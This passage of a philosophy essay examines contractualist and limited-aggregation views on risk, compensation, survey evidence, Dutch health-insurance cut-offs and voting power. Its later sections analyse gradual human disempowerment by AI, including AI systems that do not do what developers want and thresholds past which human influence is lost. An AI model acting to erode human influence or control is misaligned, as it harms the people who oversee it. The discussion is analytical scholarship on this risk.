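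Sune Holm, whom Suikkanen follows on this point, adds that activities like aviation also save lives, so banning them would lead to deaths. Richard Endörfer makes a similar argument about ambulances in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. If letting ambulances speed kills one person but saves two, the strongest complaints on each side are equal, and Scanlon's tie-breaking argument supports saving the two. The argument would not justify an ambulance running red lights to deliver medicine for a cold.

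This is a good reply for ambulances and vaccines. It works for aviation only if flights save more people than they kill, and it doesn't help with a policy whose only benefit is convenience, like the higher speed limit in Norcross's example.

Holm also answers Frick's argument that a child who dies in a mass programme has no more complaint than Clara, whose parents chose the same vaccine for her alone. Holm distinguishes between doing something wrong and making a wrong decision. Clara's parents decided sensibly, because they had every reason to expect her to live, but if she dies she may still have a full complaint. Officials who vaccinate a million children, however, know that some child will end up with that complaint. Holm must then accept that careful parents may have wronged their daughter just because she was unlucky.

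### The chance of any victim

Most defenders of the ex post method discount a complaint when there may be no victim. Suppose a new flight path crosses a remote island with one inhabitant, whose risk of dying from a falling aeroplane is one in a million. Almost certainly nobody will die, so the islander's complaint has a strength of only 0.0001 and the flights can go ahead.

Endörfer suggests that a complaint should keep its full strength once the chance of at least one victim is close to 100 per cent, and that this happens when about a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. But if their risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is only about 63 per cent. It takes about five million people to raise it above 99 per cent.

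Discounting makes the method less restrictive for small groups, but not for large ones, and most public policy affects large groups. It also makes the answer depend on how officials divide up their decisions, as in Steuwer's example of the California counties. If officials assess flight paths over millions of one-person islands one at a time, each path passes, although together the flights will almost certainly kill somebody.

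### Adding the burden of living at risk

Suikkanen keeps the victim's complaint at full strength but also lets people complain about risk. He borrows an example in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object that Jones put his life in danger. If it does fire, Smith can object both to his death and to the danger. Both complaints are Smith's, so combining them doesn't add claims across people.

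Suikkanen uses this to defend the risky vaccine in Frick's example. A child who dies has the strongest complaint about harm. But a child whose leg the safer vaccine paralyses can complain about the paralysis and also about living under a policy that was certain to cause it. If the second complaint is strong enough, the risky vaccine is the better choice.

Complaints about risk would have to be very strong to justify choosing the risky vaccine. On Rüger's figures, losing the use of a leg is a fifth as bad as death, so the harms have strengths of 20 and 100. Suppose a complaint about risk is as strong as the harm multiplied by its probability. Adding this to the harm itself gives a total of 40 for the paralysed child and 100.1 for the dead child. The risky vaccine is favoured only if complaints about risk count more than four times as much as that. In the flight example, they would have to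 count about a hundred times as much. Describing a certain injury as a risk is also odd, since this seems to count the same injury twice.

Suikkanen says that some version of his view will match the right answers in such cases, whatever they are, because nothing fixes how much a complaint about risk should weigh. This shows that the ex post method doesn't have to ban useful activities. But an official can't use a theory this flexible to decide which risks to allow.

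Suikkanen also thinks the view does better than Frick's with the trapped miner, Gareth. An ordinary ex post comparison favours the safety measures, which would save more lives than a rescue. But Suikkanen adds that Gareth could object to losing the help that people in a community promise one another, and he thinks this is enough to favour rescuing him. With a million other miners, he says, those who die without the safety measures could object to having lived under such a dangerous rule. But in both cases, each miner's risk is two percentage points higher without the measures. The extra danger has to come from how often the rule would apply during a miner's life, and adding more miners doesn't change that.

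### Fifty cents for an arm

People harmed by a useful activity may have a claim to compensation even if the activity was permissible. Endörfer argues that the ex ante method can't explain this properly. In his example, ten million people who never fly each have a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The government could pay each victim that sum, or pay everyone at risk fifty cents in advance and give the victims nothing more.

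Both schemes are worth fifty cents to each person beforehand, so on the ex ante method nobody has a reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment were a dollar, everyone would have a reason to prefer the second. After the accident, the government could tell Jeb that it had already paid him, which Endörfer calls callous.

The ex post method gives a better answer because it is based on Jeb's situation after the accident. If he receives $500,000, he no longer has a strong complaint, and the flights can continue. Compensation also answers part of the air-travel objection. But it doesn't make everything permissible. Someone who fires a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs does wrong even if he pays for the damage.

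Defenders of the ex ante method can say that people dislike risk, so Jeb might value insurance at more than fifty cents. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would make up for that. They can also say that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency treatment, the theory is still callous. If it requires help as generous as full compensation, the ex post method would permit the flights too, so the ex ante method loses its main advantage.

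The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. It would make the two methods equally good in cases like Jeb's, and that wouldn't refute either of them. Frick's decomposition test also offers a way to require compensation, because under this test officials must be able to justify each action when they take it. By the time they refuse to pay Jeb, his loss is certain. About ten people will suffer such injuries, so paying them all would cost a hundred million passengers five cents each.

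Nobody can compensate a person who has died. Endörfer accepts that the ex post method forbids flights that kill people on the ground and save too few lives to make up for those deaths. He suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over residential areas, and that governments shouldn't set speed limits that are almost certain to kill. So compensation doesn't weaken Ashford's objection for the hundred deaths in the first example.

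### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Longtermists think that improving the distant future is often the best way to do good, because so many people may live then. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that people who reject full aggregation should disagree, whichever way they judge risk. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to cure ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research. A country of a hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, and the research would halve that risk. On average, the research saves fifty lives.

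On the ex ante method, each citizen's claim has a strength of only 0.00005. The ex post method doesn't favour the research just because fifty is more than ten, since the research can't save exactly fifty people. It has a one in two million chance of saving everyone, and otherwise it saves no one. If Arthur discounts each citizen's complaint by that chance, the complaint's strength is again 0.00005.

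Limited aggregation doesn't change the result if such weak claims are irrelevant to a patient's claim to life. Curran, like Steuwer, argues that they are by applying Voorhoeve's permission test to risks. A man who sees a child choking across the road must cross to help, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him, so a citizen's tiny risk doesn't count against a patient's life either.

Curran admits that the argument may also lead to conclusions that seem wrong. In an example from Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project could protect them, but the same money would save one patient elsewhere. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, and most people would expect a government to choose it, yet both methods seem to favour saving the patient.

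Curran replies that governments can justify disaster protection as a whole programme. A single flood barrier may never save anyone, but many barriers and evacuation plans together almost certainly will. She doubts that this helps with the distant future, because our influence over it is so uncertain that we would need an impractical number of projects. The reply could also justify a useless project because it is part of a successful programme. And if a programme has only a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, strict contractualists would still prefer a certain rescue. Limited aggregators can do better here, because complaints with a strength of 70 are clearly relevant to one with a strength of 100.

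### Bednets and asteroids

Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator use the ex ante method to defend a similar conclusion in Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bednets. They compare Amy, who has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, with 200 people who each have a 1 per cent chance. Removing all the risk from the 200 would save two lives on average, while removing Amy's would save half a life. They think contractualists should probably help Amy because her claim is much stronger. For the same reason, they favour bednets over a tiny reduction in the risk that an asteroid destroys humanity.

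They concede that a high enough risk from AI would reverse this, if a donor could reduce it by enough for people alive today. They take 0.01 percentage points as a typical reduction, which gives each person a claim of strength 0.01. A commenter suggested that a net might lower an unusually vulnerable person's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, which gives a claim of 0.3. With a cut-off of one tenth, work on AI risk would start to count against that claim if it lowered everyone's risk by 0.03 percentage points, and it would easily outweigh the claim because it would protect billions of people.

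The main reply to Fischer is that the ex ante method treats statistical victims so badly that its conclusions deserve little weight. One commenter imagines that we can shoot down only one of two missiles. The first will kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The second will kill a thousand people somewhere in the world's large cities, but nobody knows whom. As with the trapped miner, the method favours the one known victim. Likewise, if a billion dollars could save one identified patient, the method would favour saving her over buying bednets that would save a great many children whom nobody can identify in advance.

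Fischer called this problem "bad but not a dealbreaker", since every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere. He wanted only to show that someone who gives contractualism some weight shouldn't spend everything on preventing extinction. That conclusion is modest, but the missile example still makes it hard to trust the method in just the kind of case he uses it for. Another commenter, Jakob, thought that the more plausible versions of limited aggregation are compatible with work on extinction risks.

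On one such version, we would decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for their improbability. One person's claim to avoid death is relevant to another's, so Arthur should count all hundred million citizens. Their discounted claims total 5,000 against the patients' 1,000, which favours the research. Curran, who credits this objection to Kacper Kowalczyk, replies with the case of the flight path over the island. A traveller's convenience is irrelevant to a death, so if we ignored probability when deciding relevance, one islander's one-in-a-million risk of death would be enough to rule out the flights.

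To avoid this, a limited aggregator could decide whether a claim is relevant by comparing the full harm behind it with the discounted strength of the competing claim. The travellers' convenience would then count against the islander's tiny risk, and the citizens' possible deaths would count against the patients' certain ones. But this means abandoning the permission test, under which the man must cross the road. It would also let a tiny chance of saving an enormous population outweigh the certain rescue of ten people, which Curran wanted to rule out.

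## Do most people reject unlimited adding-up?

Limited aggregation depends heavily on the judgements that enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death and that no number of headaches does. Its defenders often call these judgements common sense. If most people don't share them, there is less reason to accept the circles and reversals that the view produces. A health service that spends public money also needs the public to find its principles reasonable.

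In surveys, most people refuse to let minor ailments outweigh a life, however many there are. But limited aggregation also requires letting serious harms add up, and only about a fifth to a third of respondents outside philosophy departments do both.

### Lives, legs and toenails

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) described three conditions to British adults in an online survey. The first was a fungal infection that makes toenails yellow, thick and slightly itchy, the second was paraplegia, and the third was a disorder that causes painful muscle contractions and kills people about thirty months after symptoms begin.

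Respondents first rated how hard each condition is to live with, from 0 to 100. They then advised a health system director who could fund only one of two programmes, one for the fatal disorder and one for another condition. Every respondent compared the fatal disorder once with the nail disease and once with paraplegia. They said whether the director should cure the fatal disorder, cure the other condition or give both equal priority if each programme would cure 100 people. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding. They could give a number, say that they didn't know the number, or say that no number was large enough.

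In Luptakova and Voorhoeve's final sample of 389, 71 per cent said that no number of nail cures could match saving the 100 lives, but only 13 per cent said this about paraplegia cures. They started with 446 responses and excluded two duplicates, two with errors about the respondent's sex, and 53 from people who didn't rate the fatal disorder worst and the nail disease mildest.

Fewer people fit limited aggregation than these figures suggest, because 39 per cent gave paraplegia and the fatal disorder equal priority when each programme would cure 100 people. Under every theory in the table below, the worse condition comes first in that case. But someone who thinks paraplegia is nearly as bad as the fatal disorder can sensibly give them equal priority, so the narrow count does not exclude people for this answer if they rated the two within ten points of each other.

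| Pattern of answers | Broad count of refusals | Narrow count of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Limited aggregation | 25% | 33% |
| Full aggregation | 10% | 12% |
| Leximin | 12% | 12% |
| None of these | About 53% | 44% |

Luptakova and Voorhoeve chose the ten-point margin after collecting the data, so the 33 per cent figure depends partly on their judgement. On either count, limited aggregation is the most common of the three theories, but most people don't hold it.

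Taurek's view might explain many of the answers that fit none of the theories. On his view, if a person may save his own legs rather than a stranger's life, a bystander may help either group of 100. About 20 per cent of respondents gave the two groups equal priority despite seeing a large difference in severity, and another 6 per cent preferred to cure paraplegia. But some of these respondents may have had other reasons. One preferred to cure paraplegia because people with the fatal disease "will not suffer indefinitely". The rating question may have encouraged this thought, since respondents had to rate how hard a condition is to live with, not how bad it is to die from it.

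Luptakova and Voorhoeve also tested whether people simply defend what they think the health system already does. They told one group that the system covered none of the three conditions, a second that it covered only the milder ones, and a third that it covered only the fatal one. People told that it covered none gave an average of 0.78 "no number" answers out of two. The average was about 0.18 higher among those told that it covered the fatal condition, while being told that it covered the milder ones had no clear effect.

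The increase was no longer statistically significant once Luptakova and Voorhoeve adjusted for traits such as age and health, or left out people who had misunderstood what the system covered. They conclude that there is no robust evidence of an effect. But leaving those people out hardly changed the size of the estimate, so the increase may have lost significance because the sample was smaller.

### How the question changes the answer

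*Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve 2020) reviews several earlier surveys that asked similar questions. Peter Ubel and colleagues (1996) asked 42 American students how many people would have to be cured of a cyst, or of a benign brain tumour, to match the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. The cysts caused occasional mild pain, and the tumours caused frequent, severe headaches. Laura Damschroder and colleagues (2007) asked 827 Americans to choose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing larger numbers of people of paraplegia or of paralysis in one foot. Rüger (2015) asked 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, whether enough headaches or cases of paraplegia should take priority over a life.

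More recently, Kneer and Viehoff recruited 383 Americans for the three experiments in *Partial Aggregation* and analysed the answers of 324. In the first experiment, 77 people compared four conditions in pairs, including the appendicitis, cysts and tumours from Ubel's study. For each pair, they said how many patients with the milder condition there would have to be before a hospital should treat them instead of ten patients with the worse one.

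| Survey | No number of minor harms is enough | No number of serious harms is enough | Only serious harms can be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 40% (cysts) | 5% (tumours) | 36% |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 24% (foot paralysis) | 4% (paraplegia) | 20% |
| Rüger | 95% (headaches) | 32% (paraplegia) | 64% |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 71% (nail disease) | 13% (paraplegia) | 25–33% |
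| Kneer and Viehoff | 94% (cysts) | 68% (tumours) | 26–32% |

The figures for Damschroder's survey are Voorhoeve's estimates. They probably understate support for limited aggregation, because paralysis in one foot is still a serious harm. Rüger's respondents chose to answer a survey about aggregation, so they probably had an unusual interest in the subject.

Kneer and Viehoff put support for limited aggregation at 58 per cent because they counted everyone who answered "no number" in some but not all of the six comparisons, including people who gave that answer five times. The range in the table covers only people who would let tumours, but not cysts, outweigh the ten deaths. 56 per cent said that no number of damaged knees could outweigh ten of the tumours, although participants rated the tumours as only moderately worse. Some people may have been choosing the worse condition each time without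 thinking much about numbers.

Ubel's students were far more willing to trade than Kneer and Viehoff's participants, even though the illnesses were the same. Ubel asked about equal benefit, while Kneer and Viehoff asked what a doctor should choose. Someone can think curing a million cysts brings more total benefit than saving ten lives and still think the doctor should save the lives. Kneer and Viehoff also let participants answer that no number would be enough, which probably made refusing easier. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, though in every survey people refused more often when the difference in severity was larger.

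### Can anyone picture a billion headaches?

Parfit and the philosopher John Broome thought we should distrust our intuitions about very large numbers. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggested that people may hardly feel any difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. If each additional headache adds less than the one before to how bad the total feels, a billion headaches may feel less bad than one death. That feeling would be mistaken if the billionth person's headache matters as much as the first person's.

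Psychologists have found a similar pattern when people place numbers on a line. Young children put 3 about halfway between 0 and 10, and so do unschooled people in some Amazonian communities. This suggests that people without training judge numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, by ratios rather than differences. One reply is that a logarithm has no upper limit, so some number of headaches should still feel worse than a death.

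That reply is weak, because the necessary number could be too large for anyone to consider. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the number of sufferers adds as much felt badness as the first sufferer did. If a death feels like 100 and one headache like 0.01, ten billion headaches feel like only 0.11. But 32 cases of paraplegia, at 40 each, would feel slightly worse than the death. A person with this bias would therefore give the same answers that limited aggregation recommends.

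The debunkers have the difficult task of showing that people value harms the way children place numbers on a line. Schooling corrects the children's placement, and by about age ten they put 3 roughly in the right place.

A poor grasp of large numbers also does not easily explain the results of Kneer and Viehoff's second experiment. In the scenario, Sally has one dose of antidote and can save either Ms Smith or Ms Jones from a snakebite. If she saves Ms Jones, she can also give Ms Jones's husband an aspirin for a headache that would otherwise last half an hour. About 55 per cent of participants said that Sally should toss a coin, although only one headache was involved. When the husband would otherwise have a mild headache about once a week for life, only 22 per cent preferred the coin toss, and 67 per cent said that Sally should save Ms Jones.

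These answers count against local matching, which requires Sally to save Ms Jones in both versions. They fit Hart's view better, because he thinks a harm can be too small to outweigh a life but serious enough to break a tie. The weekly headache may be such a harm, since it sounds about as minor as the cysts that 94 per cent of people refused to count in the first experiment. But fewer than sixty people answered the version with the ordinary headache, so the true share who would toss a coin could be below half.

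Voorhoeve bases a more favourable explanation on his permission test. He suggests that people refuse to add up minor harms because they imagine being each person in turn. If he is right, their views about what they may do for themselves should match their views about which harms count.

Kneer and Viehoff tested this in their third experiment. They asked 138 people about a hospital near a sawmill that could either treat many severed fingers or save one patient with a head injury every three months. About 66 per cent said it should save the patient, however many fingers were at stake. Participants then named the most serious injury they would have a duty to accept to rescue someone from a burning building. On Voorhoeve's account, someone who thinks fingers don't count against a life should also accept a duty to lose a finger to save a life. But 41 per cent of those who refused to count fingers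 said their duty stopped short of losing one.

Kneer and Viehoff found no significant correlation between the two sets of answers. There may still be a weak link. Of the people who would let enough fingers outweigh the life, 60 per cent said that they could keep their own finger, a result that was significant on one of the statistical tests. Overall, about six in ten participants gave a pair of answers that fits Voorhoeve's account, compared with about half expected by chance. Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge that these results don't refute his rationale, which is about what people are in fact permitted to do for themselves. But the results make it less likely that the rationale explains most people's answers.

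Even if sympathy explains why some people reject unlimited adding-up, a full aggregator can reply that sympathy may miss the importance of numbers, because we can imagine being one headache sufferer but not a billion of them.

A better way to separate the explanations would be to look for choices that form a circle, as in Mann's example of a death, injuries and headaches. Someone who follows Voorhoeve's rule could choose this way when comparing two programmes at a time. Someone who merely underestimates large numbers would give each programme a fixed value, so their choices should never form a circle.

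### The Dutch cut-off

In 2006 a Dutch advisory council proposed that public insurance should not cover conditions with an annual burden below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. For conditions above that threshold, the insurance would pay more per healthy year gained the worse the condition was. Voorhoeve calculates that under this proposal, curing twelve 20-year-olds of paraplegia would take priority over saving one 20-year-old's life, but curing nail infections would not, however many people were cured.

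Voorhoeve defends the general idea but disagrees with the council's cut-off. A 20-year-old with a condition whose burden is 0.09 a year until he dies at 80 loses the equivalent of 5.4 healthy years. The council's rule would give him nothing, though hardly anyone thinks he would have to give up five years of life to save a stranger. Voorhoeve would measure the loss over a whole life, and tentatively suggests a cut-off of no more than a third of a healthy year.

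Officials found the rule hard to apply. *Ziektelast in de praktijk* (2018), a guide from the Dutch health-care institute, Zorginstituut Nederland, explains that a 2002 attempt to exclude low-burden conditions failed because many of them become serious later. Fungal nails, for example, can be dangerous for people with HIV. In 2011 the government wanted to remove such conditions from the basic insurance package and asked CVZ, the institute's predecessor, how to do it. CVZ's 2012 report described the same problem.

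The institute now measures burden as the share of a patient's remaining healthy life that an illness takes. Losing one healthy year is therefore a burden of 0.2 for someone with five left, but less than 0.02 for someone with sixty. Under the 2018 guide, treatments for conditions with a burden below 0.1 do not "in principle" qualify for the basic package. But under Zorginstituut Nederland's *Afwegingskader noodzakelijk te verzekeren* (2023), a low burden does not rule out a treatment by itself, and is weighed alongside other considerations such as cost and the effect on vulnerable people.

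The cut-off was still in place in October 2025, according to MAUG's *Naar maatschappelijk aanvaardbare prijzen voor dure medicijnen* (2025), a joint report by the institute and two Dutch regulators. In advising the health minister on the basic package, the institute counts a treatment as cost-effective at up to €20,000 per QALY for burdens from 0.1 to 0.4, and at up to €80,000 for the most severe conditions. Experts have advised the government to use one figure for all conditions, and the institute planned to finish a revised framework during 2026. The Dutch rule is therefore a presumption against paying for minor ailments, weaker than the ban that philosophers usually describe.

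Before writing the report, MAUG commissioned a forum of 24 citizens and a survey of 884 people on what could justify a high price for a medicine. The forum's priorities included the size of the health gain and the severity of the illness. This somewhat supports giving priority to the worse off, but it doesn't show whether the Dutch public would let many small benefits outweigh a life.

What people tolerate in practice is also evidence of their views. Broome, like Hausman, notes that nobody seems to object when health services treat minor ailments. Broome's example is the painkillers that British hospitals give to patients with headaches, which eventually cost enough to cure a few people of severe illnesses. Voorhoeve replies that comfortable patients may recover better, and that handing out cheap pills is easier than charging for them. This is a fair defence of the hospitals, but most people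 probably haven't thought of it. They may not notice the trade-off when nobody asks them to compare relieving headaches with saving lives.

### From health to influence

Judgments about health cases may not apply to influence. In 2015, Frank Cowell, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden asked 642 British and Norwegian students about income instead. The question was whether it would be a good idea to take £1 from every rich person, however many there were, if one poor person gained enough. About a third said yes and also rejected leximin. But losing £1 may make no real difference to a rich person, so these students might still object if each small loss mattered.

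In all these surveys, the person with the most at stake was sick, disabled, dying or poor. A company or person who gains a great deal by adopting AI may already be comfortable, and some of the people who lose a little influence may be much worse off. Someone who would save a life rather than cure any number of nail infections could therefore think, without contradiction, that many small losses of influence outweigh the adopter's gain.

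## How large is a small loss of influence?

We can't use limited aggregation to decide whether losses of influence outweigh a gain until we know how much each person loses. On the scale used so far, with a cut-off of one tenth, a loss as weak as a one-day headache (0.01) counts only against claims of 0.1 or less, while a loss of 10 counts even against a death. Health economists measure illness in QALYs, but there is no accepted unit for influence. Voting is the easiest place to start, because mathematicians have worked out how likely one vote is to matter.

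### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Lionel Penrose defined voting power as the chance that one person's vote decides the result when everybody else votes at random. As *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) explains, an extra vote is decisive only if the others are tied, or as near to a tie as an odd number allows. With two other voters, two of the four possible combinations of votes are ties, so the chance is one half. With four others, six of the sixteen combinations are ties, so the chance falls to three eighths. For a large number of voters, N, the chance is close to the square root of 2/(πN), so quadrupling the number of voters only halves each person's voting power.

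Real voters don't behave like tossed coins. In a million coin tosses, heads would make up between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, and few real elections are that close. If each of a million voters instead had a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, the probability of a tie would be about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Voters also react to the same news and to each other. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) notes that if everyone in a state voted the same way, a citizen's power would be inversely proportional to the state's population, not to its square root.

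Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. To see why, suppose the yes vote is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent. With a million voters there are about 100,000 possible totals, and an extra vote changes the result at only one of them. Doubling the number of voters doubles the number of totals, which halves the chance that the extra vote is decisive.

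| Voters | Chance of deciding if everyone tosses a coin | Chance if any result from 45 to 55 per cent is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 10 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 800 million |

A voter's influence also depends on electoral rules. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used polls from the week before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate the chance that a voter's state would be both tied and needed to win. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

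### Why influence does not divide like money

Suppose the wrong president would harm a voter as much as a thousand headaches, a strength of 10. If one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, a single headache is 60,000 times worse for that voter than losing their vote.

One reply is that a vote affects everybody. In *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), Toby Ord argues that a vote's chance of being decisive among N voters can't be much lower than 1 in N unless the result is a foregone conclusion. He assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. The number of people affected also grows with N, which offsets the smaller chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate is worth $1,000 more to the average citizen, a vote with a 1 in N chance of deciding is worth about $1,000 to the country. But nearly all of that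 benefit goes to other people, so it doesn't strengthen the voter's own claim.

The low figure is right for someone who loses her vote while everyone else keeps theirs, because elections go on as before and politicians still have to please people much like her. But if everyone loses the vote, her government no longer has to answer to voters. By contrast, someone who loses £1 has £1 less to spend whether or not her neighbours also lose £1.

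The value of a share of influence also depends on who holds the rest. Suppose a hundred people each own one share in a company that decides everything by majority vote. If one of them takes half a share from each of the others, she ends up with 50.5 shares and can decide every vote herself. The others still own half a share each, but they no longer have any control over the company. If she had instead taken 50p from people who each had £1, they could still have spent the remaining 50p.

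### How AI could reduce people's influence

People have influence not only through their votes but also, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes from wages, and on people to staff its offices and army, has to keep many of them on its side. Companies need workers and customers. Culture has to spread through people, which limits how harmful it can be to them. As AI takes over this work, these pressures weaken even if everyone can still vote.

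The losses can also reinforce each other. If AI-run companies bring in most of the money, for example, they may gain more say over the law, and looser laws may then let them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still prosper, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

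*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people could also lose influence through everyday use of AI. If people working with AI produce things that don't reflect human values but outcompete purely human work, less and less of what matters in the economy and culture will reflect those values.

Measuring such a loss is harder than measuring voting power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes an index that runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a great deal. The index does not show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that everybody has lost half their influence or that half the population has lost all of it, and anyone comparing individual claims needs to know which.

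Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out people who notice what is happening, organise and fight back. How people respond to a technology depends on what they think it will do, much as customers who believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects trends to reverse or branch, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious upheaval. This is a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline steadily, though people can reverse a decline only while they still have enough influence to do so.

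*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that the convincing versions of the story depend either on AI systems that don't do what their developers want or on a few people gaining power over the rest. If AI systems did what people wanted, people without jobs could live on investments that AI managed for them, and governments could tax AI companies. Defenders answer that people would then rely even more on the state to protect their property and pay them. Somebody who lives only on savings has no wages to fall back on if they lose them. Their position could resemble that of the British king, in whose name the government still collects taxes although he has almost no say in how it spends them. Critics of this comparison reply that kings lost their power through wars and revolutions, which everybody noticed.

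The second half of the objection matters less here, because if a few people end up with most of the influence, everyone else has still lost influence.

### Many losses to the same person

A person can lose influence through thousands of separate decisions. Suppose that losing all of one's influence has a strength of 20, and that each handover to AI takes away a ten-thousandth of that influence. The loss from one handover then has a strength of 0.002, a fifth that of a headache. After 5,000 handovers, the total loss has a strength of 10, which is enough to count against a death.

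These losses all fall on one person, who can object to them together, as with the small risks from a thousand chemicals. Scanlon accepts this kind of adding up. He quotes Parfit's example of pollution, in which each act may cost other people less than ten cents or shorten their lives by less than a minute. If a million such acts each shorten the same person's life by half a minute, that person loses almost a year.

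This shows that the total loss is serious, but not that any one handover is wrong. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon says he had overlooked this gap. A single act of pollution does almost no harm, so its effects can't explain why it is wrong. He now thinks it is usually wrong because it breaks an established rule that people need in order to protect themselves from the combined harm. The rule must be widely accepted and must not be unfair or more burdensome than necessary.

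When people need such a rule but don't have one, Scanlon thinks they have to help establish it. They might say publicly that it is needed and show that they are willing to follow it. Quietly acting as if the rule already existed isn't enough, especially when several rules would work and people have to settle on one.

No widely accepted rule limits how much influence an organisation may take from people by handing decisions to AI. On Scanlon's account, an organisation that hands over one more decision might not wrong anyone by that act alone, but it does wrong if it makes no effort to help establish a rule. This account is more useful than telling each organisation to assess its own small trade-off, which went badly for the 333 people in Sakamoto's example. But under a rule, organisations might have to give up useful AI again and again, and Scanlon counts repeated burdens on the people who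 must follow a rule as well as on those it protects.

### Steps that nobody notices

In the example above, each handover takes the same amount of influence. Control of a company works differently, because somebody who collects shares one at a time gains control all at once, on reaching a majority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to look for similar thresholds in society, beyond which human influence is critically compromised. The paper also warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

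Parfit's best-known example of harm from tiny steps is the harmless torturers, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Each of a thousand torturers used to torture his own victim by turning a switch a thousand times. The victim couldn't feel the difference any one turn made, but was in severe pain by the end. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

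Parfit thought it absurd that this change could make torture permissible. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself. He also thought that someone's pain can get slightly worse without their noticing.

Shelly Kagan offered a different explanation in 2011. If a victim goes from mild pain to agony, some turn of the switch must make a difference that the victim could report. No torturer knows which turn that will be, so each risks causing a noticeable increase in pain. Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such turn. A man can go bald one hair at a time without the loss of any single hair making him bald, and pain might be vague in the same way.

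Kagan's explanation works better for votes and shares than for pain, since a majority is a sharp threshold. Suppose one of 10,000 handovers will cause each person a loss of influence with a strength of 20, but nobody knows which one. Each handover then has an expected loss of 0.002 per person, the same as when the loss was gradual. But 5,000 harmless handovers are poor evidence about the next one, because people would notice no loss before reaching the threshold.

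It also matters whether people can recover what they lose. Voters who choose badly can usually vote again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A small loss that makes later losses harder to reverse is therefore worse than its immediate effects suggest.

### Influence as equal standing

Suppose a country lets men vote but not women. A woman who objects is complaining about the insult of being excluded, not the loss of a 1 in 60 million chance of choosing the president. The insult would remain even if the men always elected the person she wanted.

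The philosopher Niko Kolodny explains such complaints in terms of social equality. People have reason to object to being below someone else in a hierarchy, even if it does them no other harm. If everyone has an equal opportunity to influence political decisions, nobody is anyone else's political inferior. On this view, a vote can matter a great deal even though it will almost certainly never decide anything.

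Thomas Christiano points out that people disagree about what justice requires and tend to favour their own interests without realising it. He argues that a government that claims to know what is best for everyone therefore can't show each citizen that it is treating them as an equal. He thinks an equal say in collective decisions can show this publicly, because people can see that others don't treat their judgement as inferior.

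These arguments imply that exclusion from politics is a serious loss, but they don't clearly imply that every small loss of influence is. In 2008, voters in New Mexico had about six times the average American's chance of deciding the presidency. Many Americans object to the Electoral College, but few would say it gives people in other states the kind of inferior status that women have when they are denied the vote. Whether people lose standing may depend more on how unequal their influence becomes, and whether they still have a real say, than on exactly how much influence each person has.

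It also matters who receives the influence. If it goes to the owners of AI companies, other people can complain that those owners rank above them. If nobody controls the AI systems and everyone loses equally, Kolodny's argument applies less easily, because he is concerned with being inferior to another person. People could still make a different complaint, that no one has any say.

Voorhoeve defines the strength of a claim in terms of well-being, so fitting standing into his rule would require a broader definition. Standing fits more easily into Scanlon's view, because he lets people reject principles for personal reasons other than their welfare.

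### Would people give it up for money?

One argument for treating small losses of influence as minor is that people who seldom use their influence might not miss some of it. About a third of eligible Americans don't vote even in presidential elections, and many who vote do little else in politics.

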